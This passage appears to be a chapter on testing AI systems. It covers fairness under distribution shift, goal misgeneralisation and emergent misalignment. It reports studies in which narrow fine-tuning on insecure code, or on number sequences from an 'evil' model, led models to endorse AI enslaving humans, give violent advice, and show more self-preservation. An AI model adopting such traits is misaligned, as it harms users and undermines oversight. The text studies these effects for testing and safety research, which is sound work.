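People usually choose the certified set because the mathematics is manageable, not because it contains the changes that cause trouble in use. Sometimes it does contain them. For example, if a heating controller's thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree, a proof for all errors up to half a degree is what its users need.

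Any fixed measure of robustness becomes less informative if developers concentrate on improving it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 74 papers that measured an additional requirement, such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the measure, and in 14 of those, they did not examine how this affected any other measure.

### When worst cases are unrealistic

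A developer could fairly object to some adversarial tests on the grounds that nobody in normal use behaves like a trained adversary. Knott and colleagues point out that an adversary with full control of the partner in Overcooked could stand in front of the serving counter. Even a very good agent could then deliver no soup, so the failure would reveal nothing about the agent. Restricting the adversary to plausible behaviour avoids this problem, but the test then depends on how well the restrictions describe real people.

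A reasonable requirement is that a competent person or another agent could have succeeded in the same situation. The Go attack easily meets this requirement, because the adversary makes only legal moves and loses to amateurs.

The objection is also reasonable when nobody has a reason or the means to cause failures. Weather isn't chosen to exploit a robot's weaknesses, so for a robot on a fenced-off farm, how often each kind of weather occurs matters more than the worst storm a simulator can produce. Even there, a large fleet will eventually meet rare conditions, and the tester has to weigh how often they occur against the harm a failure would do.

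When people can gain from a failure, its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. Before 2022, a KataGo user had almost no chance of encountering the ring attack. Finding it took over 2,000 GPU-days of computing. After the researchers published the games, other players learned the attack and used it against several of the best Go programs.

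## Testing whether fairness survives a change of population or task

An average can hide poor performance for one group, just as it hid poor performance in the warehouse with the glossy floor. Even if one hospital finds that a system makes equally few errors for all its patient groups, another hospital may not. Whether the result carries over depends on how the first hospital measured fairness and how the two hospitals differ.

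### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a system flags patients who may have a disease. Half of the patients in group A are ill, and a fifth of the patients in group B are. The system flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 5 | 8 |
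| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 89% | 67% |

The system's error rates are the same in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it flags 45% of group A and 24% of group B. It also fails calibration within groups, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of illness in every group. A doctor who treated everyone flagged would be treating a healthy person in one case out of nine in group A and one out of three in group B.

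No adjustment can give this system both equal error rates and calibration, because the two are compatible only if the groups are ill equally often or the system never makes a mistake. Even a perfect system would flag 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and so fail demographic parity.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor for each group will generally perform better for some groups than for others. Comparing error rates between groups is therefore not enough to prove that a model is bad or that it is fair. They add that fairness depends on what people do with a model's predictions, so it is not an inherent property of the model.

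The word can also refer to something else entirely. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for unfair episodes in teams of agents, where "unfair" means that the agents share the reward unevenly. They use Jain's index,

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N · Σ xᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. Three agents with equal rewards score 1, and three with rewards of 10, 10 and 0 score 0.67. A fleet of delivery robots could score 1 and still serve one neighbourhood much worse than another.

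### How fairness can disappear while the model stays the same

Suppose a medical assistant makes errors in 5% of cases in clinics and 20% in patients' homes, whoever the patient is. Two groups of patients both have half their cases in each setting, so both see an error rate of 12.5%. A second region then adopts the same assistant. There, one group has 80% of its cases in clinics and the other only 20%:

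0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

One group now sees about twice as many errors as the other, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is still 12.5%, so someone who monitors only the average would miss the gap. The gap equals 15 percentage points times the difference between the groups' shares of home cases, so the equal result in the first region depended on those shares being equal.

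Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a difference in settings explains such a gap. It compares a group's error rate with the rate that the whole population would have if it had that group's mix of settings:

T = (error rate of the group) − Σ e(v) · P(v | group)

Here e(v) is the whole population's error rate in setting v, and P(v | group) is the share of the group's cases in that setting. In the example T is zero for both groups, because the settings explain the whole gap. If T were well above zero, the group would have a higher error rate than others in the same settings.

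A result of zero does not make the gap acceptable, because patients treated at home still get more errors, perhaps only because the developers collected too little data in homes. As Pfohl and colleagues warn, the comparison cannot distinguish a setting that is inherently harder from one that the model fits badly. The result also depends on which differences the tester controls for. On US census data, the information available to the model explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income, but generally not in predictions of who had public health insurance. If the test data are a biased sample, a tester needs explicit assumptions about how the bias arose before trusting any of these comparisons.

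### Results from faces, skin and X-rays

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems that classify faces as male or female, and broke down the results by gender and skin tone. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) use one of these systems as an example in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. Its overall accuracy was 90%, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same system would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces.

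Research on generalisation has seldom dealt with this problem. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing and found that only 3% were motivated mainly by fairness. They searched for papers with forms of the word "generalise" in the title or abstract, so they probably missed some fairness studies that use other terms.

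Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained ten copies of a network to recognise skin conditions, using cases from 17 sites in two US states. They measured how often the network's top three answers included the right condition. The largest difference in this rate between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same sites and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

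Several things had changed at once. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex. The pictures differed too. For one common diagnosis in older women, a typical case had five pictures instead of three. Whether a fairness result carries over depends on which of these things change, and the answer varies with the measure:

| Result | What has to stay the same for it to carry over |
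|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | The inputs the model receives from each group |
| Gap in equalised odds | The inputs from people in each group who have the same true condition |
| Error rate for a given input | How often each answer is correct for that input |

For example, if a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same as before, the equalised odds gap stays the same but the gap in selection rates may change. The last row guarantees less than it seems to, since in the clinic example the groups' averages moved apart even though the error rate in each setting stayed the same.

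Schrouff and colleagues also tried correcting a model's unfairness before using it on a new population, and found that the correction can do harm there. They trained a model on patients in general intensive-care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on patients in cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones. Adjusting the predictions to meet equalised odds across ages in the general units reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

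The largest of these studies is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. Models that performed better on the Boston images also performed better on the others, much as the accuracy line would predict. Fairness, which they measured for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as age or sex, was far less predictable. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps between groups' error rates in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. A likely reason is that changes that barely affect overall performance can double or reverse the difference between two error rates.

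In another test, Yang and colleagues moved a model from a Californian collection to the Boston one. In California, the rates at which it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy differed by 0.1 points. In Boston they differed by 3.2 points, with the higher rate for women. The model did worse for both sexes in Boston, but the decline was much larger for women.

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model when a developer has no data from the new hospital. Averaged over 42 test settings, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's demographic group led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. They also found the conflict between measures in practice. Among models that label X-rays as healthy, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger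 gaps in calibration.

### Language models that make decisions about people

A language model can also treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models gave users of different identities equal access to answers, but that the quality of the interaction differed by identity. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the fairness of a model's explanations as a further question. A lender's model could reject two groups equally often but give one of them much less useful explanations.

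Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote fictional profiles without demographic information and gave each profile six names, each suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. A consistent difference in decisions between the six versions must then come from the name. Three Claude models and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in total.

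The same model may score the same applicant differently on two attempts, so some of the spread between names is chance. In an early draft, the researchers compared the range across six names (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs of an identical profile. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But six random numbers nearly always have a larger range than two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

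2.534σ / 1.128σ = 2.25

even if names have no effect at all. Almost all of the apparent bias came from this mismatch. Anyone who compares the best-served and worst-served of several groups can make the same mistake. The remedy is to compare the range across six groups with the range across six repeated runs.

The researchers also shuffled the group labels within each set of six to see how often chance alone would produce such consistent differences. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, four showed an effect after a correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and in each the white male names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one combination, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. The ratio is 0.77, below the 0.80 that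 US employment guidelines use as a warning sign.

The evidence that the models discriminate slightly in hiring but not in lending or triage is weak. The hiring tests used 24 profiles and the others 12, and Morla and colleagues report that none of the four effects was significant with only the first 12 hiring profiles. Names suggest social class as well as race, and with only five names per group, the effect of a group is hard to separate from the effect of particular names.

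Despite the benchmark's title, every decision was a single response. No model used a tool or saw the result of its decision, so the study does not cover differences that build up over many steps. Other work that Morla and colleagues cite suggests that such tests are needed. In a simulation of credit scoring by several agents, Madigan and colleagues found bias that they could not attribute to any one agent. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model to avoid bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once they added realistic details, even though the model and the task stayed the same.

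### Testing each group in each setting

A fairness test should start with the harm it is meant to detect. Yang and colleagues counted ill patients whose X-rays a model labelled as healthy, because that mistake can delay treatment. For an agent that handles benefit claims, the harm might be a wrong rejection, a long delay or repeated demands for documents. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) warn that such design choices affect the results and the conclusions people can draw, so testers should publish their reasons for them.

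The tester then chooses the groups, including some defined by combinations of characteristics. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* uses a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why combinations are needed. The court saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers. The paper also recommends using people's own descriptions of their race and gender, or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceive them.

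The tester needs to run separate trials for each group in each setting. In the clinic example, this gives four error rates, two for each group. As with the household robot's trials by day and at dusk, the tester can then reweight these rates for a region with a different mix of clinics and homes, which would not be possible with only the two overall rates of 12.5%.

Testing every group in every setting takes many trials. Five errors in 50 trials give an observed error rate of 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. That range includes both the 5% rate in clinics and the 20% rate in homes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 8% and 17%, a tester needs about 210 trials per group. With three settings and six groups, that comes to nearly 3,800 trials.

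Small samples can suggest differences that are not there. In one of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, the model could ask for more information before deciding, and it did so in 16.7% of cases with Black female names and 8.3% with white female names. The intervals, from 60 cases each, were 9% to 28% and 4% to 18%, and a further test found no consistent difference between the groups. A sample this small could also easily miss a real difference, so the result is not evidence of equal treatment.

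Making many comparisons also produces false alarms, because the largest gap is partly luck. Burnell and colleagues therefore advise testers to choose the important features in advance where they can and to allow for the number of comparisons. Giving every group the same task, as Morla and colleagues did, helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. The report should give each group's error rate as well as the gap, because a developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it served better.

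### Guarantees for stated shifts

Some methods are designed to ensure fairness in a new population if the developer can state how it will differ. Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in 2019, return a model only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the model meets a requirement. Stephen Giguere and colleagues extended this idea to changing populations in a family of algorithms called Shifty.

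*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes how Shifty works. Shifty trains a model on one part of the training data and uses the rest to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how unfair the model could be in the new population. This calculation requires the proportions of the demographic groups in the new population, either exactly or as a range. If the limit is low enough, Shifty returns the model.

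The clinic example shows how to use such a range when each combination of group and setting counts as a category. Suppose the gap must be at most 5 points, and the developer knows that between 40% and 60% of each group's cases will be in homes. The gap can then be at most 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, so the model passes. If the range is 20% to 80%, the gap could reach 9 points, so the model fails. This calculation treats the error rates of 5% and 20% as known, but a real test has to estimate them and therefore needs a larger margin.

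Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the Shifty experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm the claim that it comes without a loss of accuracy.

The guarantee assumes that only the proportions change and that each category otherwise stays the same. The Colombian skin cases violated this assumption, because the conditions and the pictures differed even among patients of the same age and sex. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) instead gives limits on how much fairness can deteriorate, but using them requires knowing how large the shift can be. Another approach uses only inputs whose relevant relationships stay the same. Schrouff and colleagues found that this would have left the model in their intensive-care example with no inputs.

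A bank with one loan form and good records of its applicants could plausibly state which changes in its applicants it expects and later check whether they occurred. The developer of a general agent would also have to define what counts as a harmful error in every task and predict which groups will use the agent for which tasks. A fairness guarantee for loan applications would not cover the same agent when it screens tenants, even if the applicants were the same people.

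## Testing which goals and traits the agent has learned

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill on a new task but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Tests of skill can miss this. An agent that efficiently does the wrong thing also usually causes more harm than one that gets stuck.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin in the game CoinRun to find out whether trained agents were heading for the coin or for the end of the level. In training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, so testing on new levels alone could not show which goal the agents had learned. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

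The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same. The reward had only ever been for the coin, so a badly chosen reward does not explain this behaviour. With such a reward, an agent can score well by doing something its designers did not want, but these agents scored badly on the reward they had trained on.

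A count of collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end still missed it somewhat less often than this policy, so the coin may have slightly affected their behaviour. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often.

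Two explanations remained. The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the tall wall where the coin used to be. The researchers therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. By the rule for clean records, this puts an upper limit of 2.6% on how often it would stop at the wall.

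The agent's network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

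### Separating the goal from what accompanied it

As with the lamp and the mat in the corridor, more trials do not help if the goal and a feature that accompanied it in training still coincide in the test. The tester should therefore list everything that accompanied the goal in training and test the agent in situations where these features are separated from the goal.

To find out which feature the agent follows, the tester also has to separate the features from each other, as the passable wall did. A few arrangements can be enough. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and follows either the goal or one of seven accompanying features. Three arrangements can distinguish these eight possibilities, because there are 2³ = 8 sequences of left and right, one for each possibility. If a feature is at the left door, then the left, then the right, and the agent chooses left, left, right, it is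 following that feature. The method assumes that the agent follows only one feature and that the tester has listed it.

Accompanying features can be places, appearances, numbers of objects or stages of a task. The last example in this table comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and the others come from Langosco's team.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
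|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Yellow lines only | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Short episodes, with monsters nearly always present | Long episodes, in which the monsters eventually die | Went on collecting shields instead of apples |

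Rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow line does not establish whether colour or shape matters, so going to a yellow gem instead of a line of another colour is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. Testers have to state the intended goal before the test, because otherwise they could judge any choice right or wrong afterwards.

Adding some variation to training does not always solve the problem. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In the monster game, the agent never earned reward for collecting a shield during training, so its experience contained evidence about the intended goal. But collecting too many shields lost it little reward while monsters were around. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps rather than 25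 met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

The hardest features to list are those that nobody notices because they never change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. If she always met friends in restaurants, it might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers, and keep booking them during the pandemic. They caution that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest measuring what share of constant training features cause such a failure when changed, which would be more useful to a tester than further examples.

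### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

To diagnose goal misgeneralisation, a tester has to show that the agent kept its skill. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, though not necessarily the intended one. The probability of the path is then

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · w(R)

where the sum is over possible goals R and w(R) is the weight given to each goal in advance. The other explanation is that the agent is following a fixed set of reactions without any goal, and its probability is a similar sum over possible sets of reactions.

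The researchers calculated both in a small grid. When they moved the goal and the policy went to the old location, the path was about eight million times as probable under the first explanation. When they moved the starting point and a policy that had memorised its route got stuck, the path was about 20 times as probable under the second. This calculation is impossible in a large environment, where nobody can list all the goals an agent might have.

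Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also works for language models. The agent must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, which a tester can check by seeing whether it succeeds after a little fine-tuning or with a better prompt. Without that help, it must fail at the intended task but succeed at some other one. The definition does not require the agent to have a desire or any internal representation of a goal.

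The right fix for a failing agent depends on whether it is incompetent or pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions should help if the agent is incompetent, but could make things worse if it is planning for the wrong goal.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

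DeepMind's agent that learns a route by following an expert bot is an example of a failure that nobody designed. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. It gains a point for entering a correct sphere and loses one for entering a wrong one. With n spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in 12 for five spheres, so following the expert saves a lot of trial and error.

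The developers tested whether the agent copied the expert or found its own way. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, every task had two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and the expert demonstrated only one. The agent consistently took the order it had seen, which is strong evidence that it used the expert's information. But the demonstrators in the developers' held-out tasks also knew a correct order, so the test could not show whether the agent was copying a guide or seeking reward.

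Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the bot past the obstacles and kept losing points. Its observations included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and try another order. It scored far worse than a random policy, which would usually end up with 0 or 1. When the agent instead saw the world upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map, but this lowered its score much less.

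The proposed remedy is to train the agent with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that following a partner does not always earn reward.

A few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect on a language model. Shah's team gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities. In each, the model asked the user for the missing values and then calculated the answer. Gopher also handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it first asked what 6 was, although the prompt told it to give the answer once all values were known. It had apparently learned to always ask at least one question.

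### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a language model's behaviour far outside the new data without giving it a single identifiable goal. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new cases.

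The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave violent or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On a set of questions chosen to bring out misaligned answers, it gave them 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates do not measure how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

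The researchers trained three control models. One was trained on secure code in a very similar way, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. A third was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is especially informative because only the apparent reason for the answers changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intention the answers imply, and not only to their content.

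The effect also depends on the format of the answer. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when it had to format them as code. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in the form of Python code, so a tester who used only ordinary questions would have missed their misalignment.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by another model that had been instructed to be evil. The data didn't include the instruction, but numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. GPT-4o again became misaligned, most clearly when a question was formatted like the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could still cause misalignment after 34 numbers with bad associations were removed. A developer therefore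 can't rule out the problem by reading the fine-tuning data.

Stopping fine-tuning early is not an easy way to prevent misalignment. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 training steps, while they were still improving at the coding task.

### Three attempts to predict the spread

Three studies from the second half of 2026 ask whether one can forecast such side effects.

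Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to forecast which questions would get harmful answers. When a language model reads a question, its internal signals, or activations, form a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the questions in the fine-tuning data and measured how far each test question was from the average. For a question with activations x and an average μ, the distance was

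d = 1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ · ‖μ‖)

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. They took these measurements from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They then examined the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 questions from real users, chosen because a harmful answer was possible, and GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

The models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so fine-tuning must have produced the pattern.

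In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how strengthening one trait in a model affects its other traits. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and self-preservation, one at a time in three models. They used four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They then measured the change in every other trait. The median side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change.

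The researchers compared several ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The same trait strengthened by an instruction | 0.58 |
| The model's average change when other traits are trained | 0.58 |
| The same trait strengthened by reinforcement learning | 0.42 |
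| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

The predictor in the third row gives almost the same predictions whichever trait the developer trains, yet it does as well as an experiment on the right trait. Much of what looks like a side effect of training a particular trait is therefore a general drift. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this drift moved the model back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. Hunter and colleagues conclude that no single predictor dominates and that generalisation remains hard to predict.

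Mukherjee and colleagues were more optimistic. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in other domains, such as do-it-yourself repairs. After a probit transform, the rates inside and outside the training domain fell close to a line, and for a given pair of domains, the line was roughly the same across models.

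To test this as a forecast, they fitted the line to four models and used it on the fifth. They scored the forecasts with

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

where the mean is the fifth model's own average outside the training domain. A forecast that is no better than this average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both, so the higher score for sycophancy probably reflects a wider range of rates rather than more precise forecasts. For unsafe advice, seven of 50 tests scored below zero.

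### Why the conclusions differ

The three studies forecast different things from different information:

| Study | What it forecasts | What the forecaster needs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which questions get harmful answers | The training questions and the model before fine-tuning | Six, with 14 to 32 billion parameters |
| Hunter and colleagues | Which other traits change, and by how much | Best: the same experiment on other models | Three, with nine to 120 billion parameters |
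| Mukherjee and colleagues | How often the same trait appears in another domain | Its rate in the training domain after fine-tuning, and results from other models | Five, with seven to 14 billion parameters |

Mukherjee's team had the easiest task, because they already knew which trait the model had learned and how strongly, and only had to predict how far it had spread. Hunter's team had to predict changes in traits that the training data did not target. A developer who strengthens cooperation wants to know whether the model will also comply with harmful requests more often, and a line that predicts cooperation in different domains would not help with that.

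Li's team used the least information, but their result is weaker than it looks from the correlation of −0.73. For each model, that figure uses the network layer that gave the strongest correlation. A forecaster would not know which layer that was in advance, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's scores.

The researchers sorted the questions by distance, put up to 20 in each group and correlated the groups' average distance with the average harmfulness of their answers. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. If that variation is independent of distance, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single questions would produce one of −0.73 across groups of 20. The method is therefore better at finding high-risk kinds of question than at predicting the answer to a particular question.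 It failed when the researchers reworded questions or added random fragments of text to them. These changes often greatly altered the harmfulness of the answers, but the correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07.

Forecasts for single questions can improve when some results from the fine-tuned model are available. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on activations from before fine-tuning and scores from after it. The predictor explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of its training.

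The headline numbers are also on different scales. A rank correlation of 0.71 corresponds very roughly to an R² of 0.5, and it ignores consistent over- or underestimation, which the R² in Mukherjee's study penalises. Given these differences, the studies are compatible. Forecasts are fairly good when a developer can see what the same fine-tuning did to other models, but the evidence supports only rough forecasts for a data set that nobody has tried on any model.

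### A persona or generalisation from the data

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model takes on a persona. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and later training makes it act as a helpful assistant. A person who gives an unsuspecting user insecure code is probably malicious, so fine-tuning on such code would make the model more likely to act as a malicious character, who would also give harmful advice on other subjects. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed a general version of this idea, the persona selection model, in 2026.

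The control in which users asked for insecure code supports this explanation, since someone who gives a teacher insecure code on request is not being malicious. Researchers have also found internal features connected with a "misaligned persona" and can use them to increase or reduce misaligned behaviour.

Li and colleagues argue instead that the model generalises from its fine-tuning data to similar inputs. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between an input's distance from the fine-tuning data and the harmfulness of the response was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona, because such a persona should appear regardless of distance. However, the average of −0.08 is not very informative, because the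 four values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

Their second argument is stronger. Earlier researchers had found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent misalignment in general, whatever the training data. Li's team took a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both versions had learned the same persona in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

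These results are evidence against a single switch between a good and an evil character. They do not rule out a persona that appears more often in situations resembling the training data, which would also produce a correlation with distance. Distance cannot explain the whole effect, because Li's main measure uses only the questions in the training data and would be the same if the answers were harmless. The measure can help forecast where misalignment will appear, but not whether a data set will cause it.

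Changing one part of the data at a time gives some evidence both for and against the persona explanation. When the code stayed the same but the users asked for its flaws, the broad misalignment did not appear, as the explanation predicts. When Li's team kept the content but changed its format from advice to code, the misalignment rate fell by about half. A simple persona explanation does not account for such a large drop, since the advice was just as bad in either format.

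The results on other traits are similarly mixed. Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that rise and fall together in all three models. These groups partly resemble patterns in human personality. One group combines narcissism, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. But training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. The persona selection model also does not explain why the side effects depended on the training method.

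Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that such forgetting is hard to separate from generalisation, and the drift in Qwen3.5-9B fits this explanation. Forgetting cannot be the only cause, because training on secure code should also cause it but did not produce similar misalignment. Betley's team also found the effect in a model that had never been trained as an assistant and so had no safety training to forget.

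In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that supporters of the rival explanations have used different models, data and training procedures, so nobody has been able to test the explanations against each other properly.

### Testing a model after fine-tuning

Since forecasts are unreliable for new data, a developer has to test the model again after fine-tuning, even if the new data look harmless. In Hunter's study, fine-tuning on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests in all three models, and training a model to claim that it is sentient increased self-preservation. Each result comes from one training run per model, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the agreement between models makes chance a less likely explanation.

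Such a test needs more than a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with weapons of mass destruction. Models with almost the same overall rate on the usual questions could differ widely in these behaviours. A developer might accept a model that has become more sycophantic but not one that has become more deceptive, and the overall rate would not distinguish them.

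Their benchmark, EMERGE, is also designed to check that the change is real and has spread beyond the training data. It compares each model with the same model before fine-tuning. It leaves out questions from the training domain, so a request for malware does not count when the model has trained on insecure code. It also tracks coherence and general ability, because a model can give bad answers when fine-tuning has damaged its abilities. For 12 of the 13 data sets, the researchers trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. Misalignment in the control models stayed close to zero, so neither the questions nor fine-tuning alone can explain the effect.

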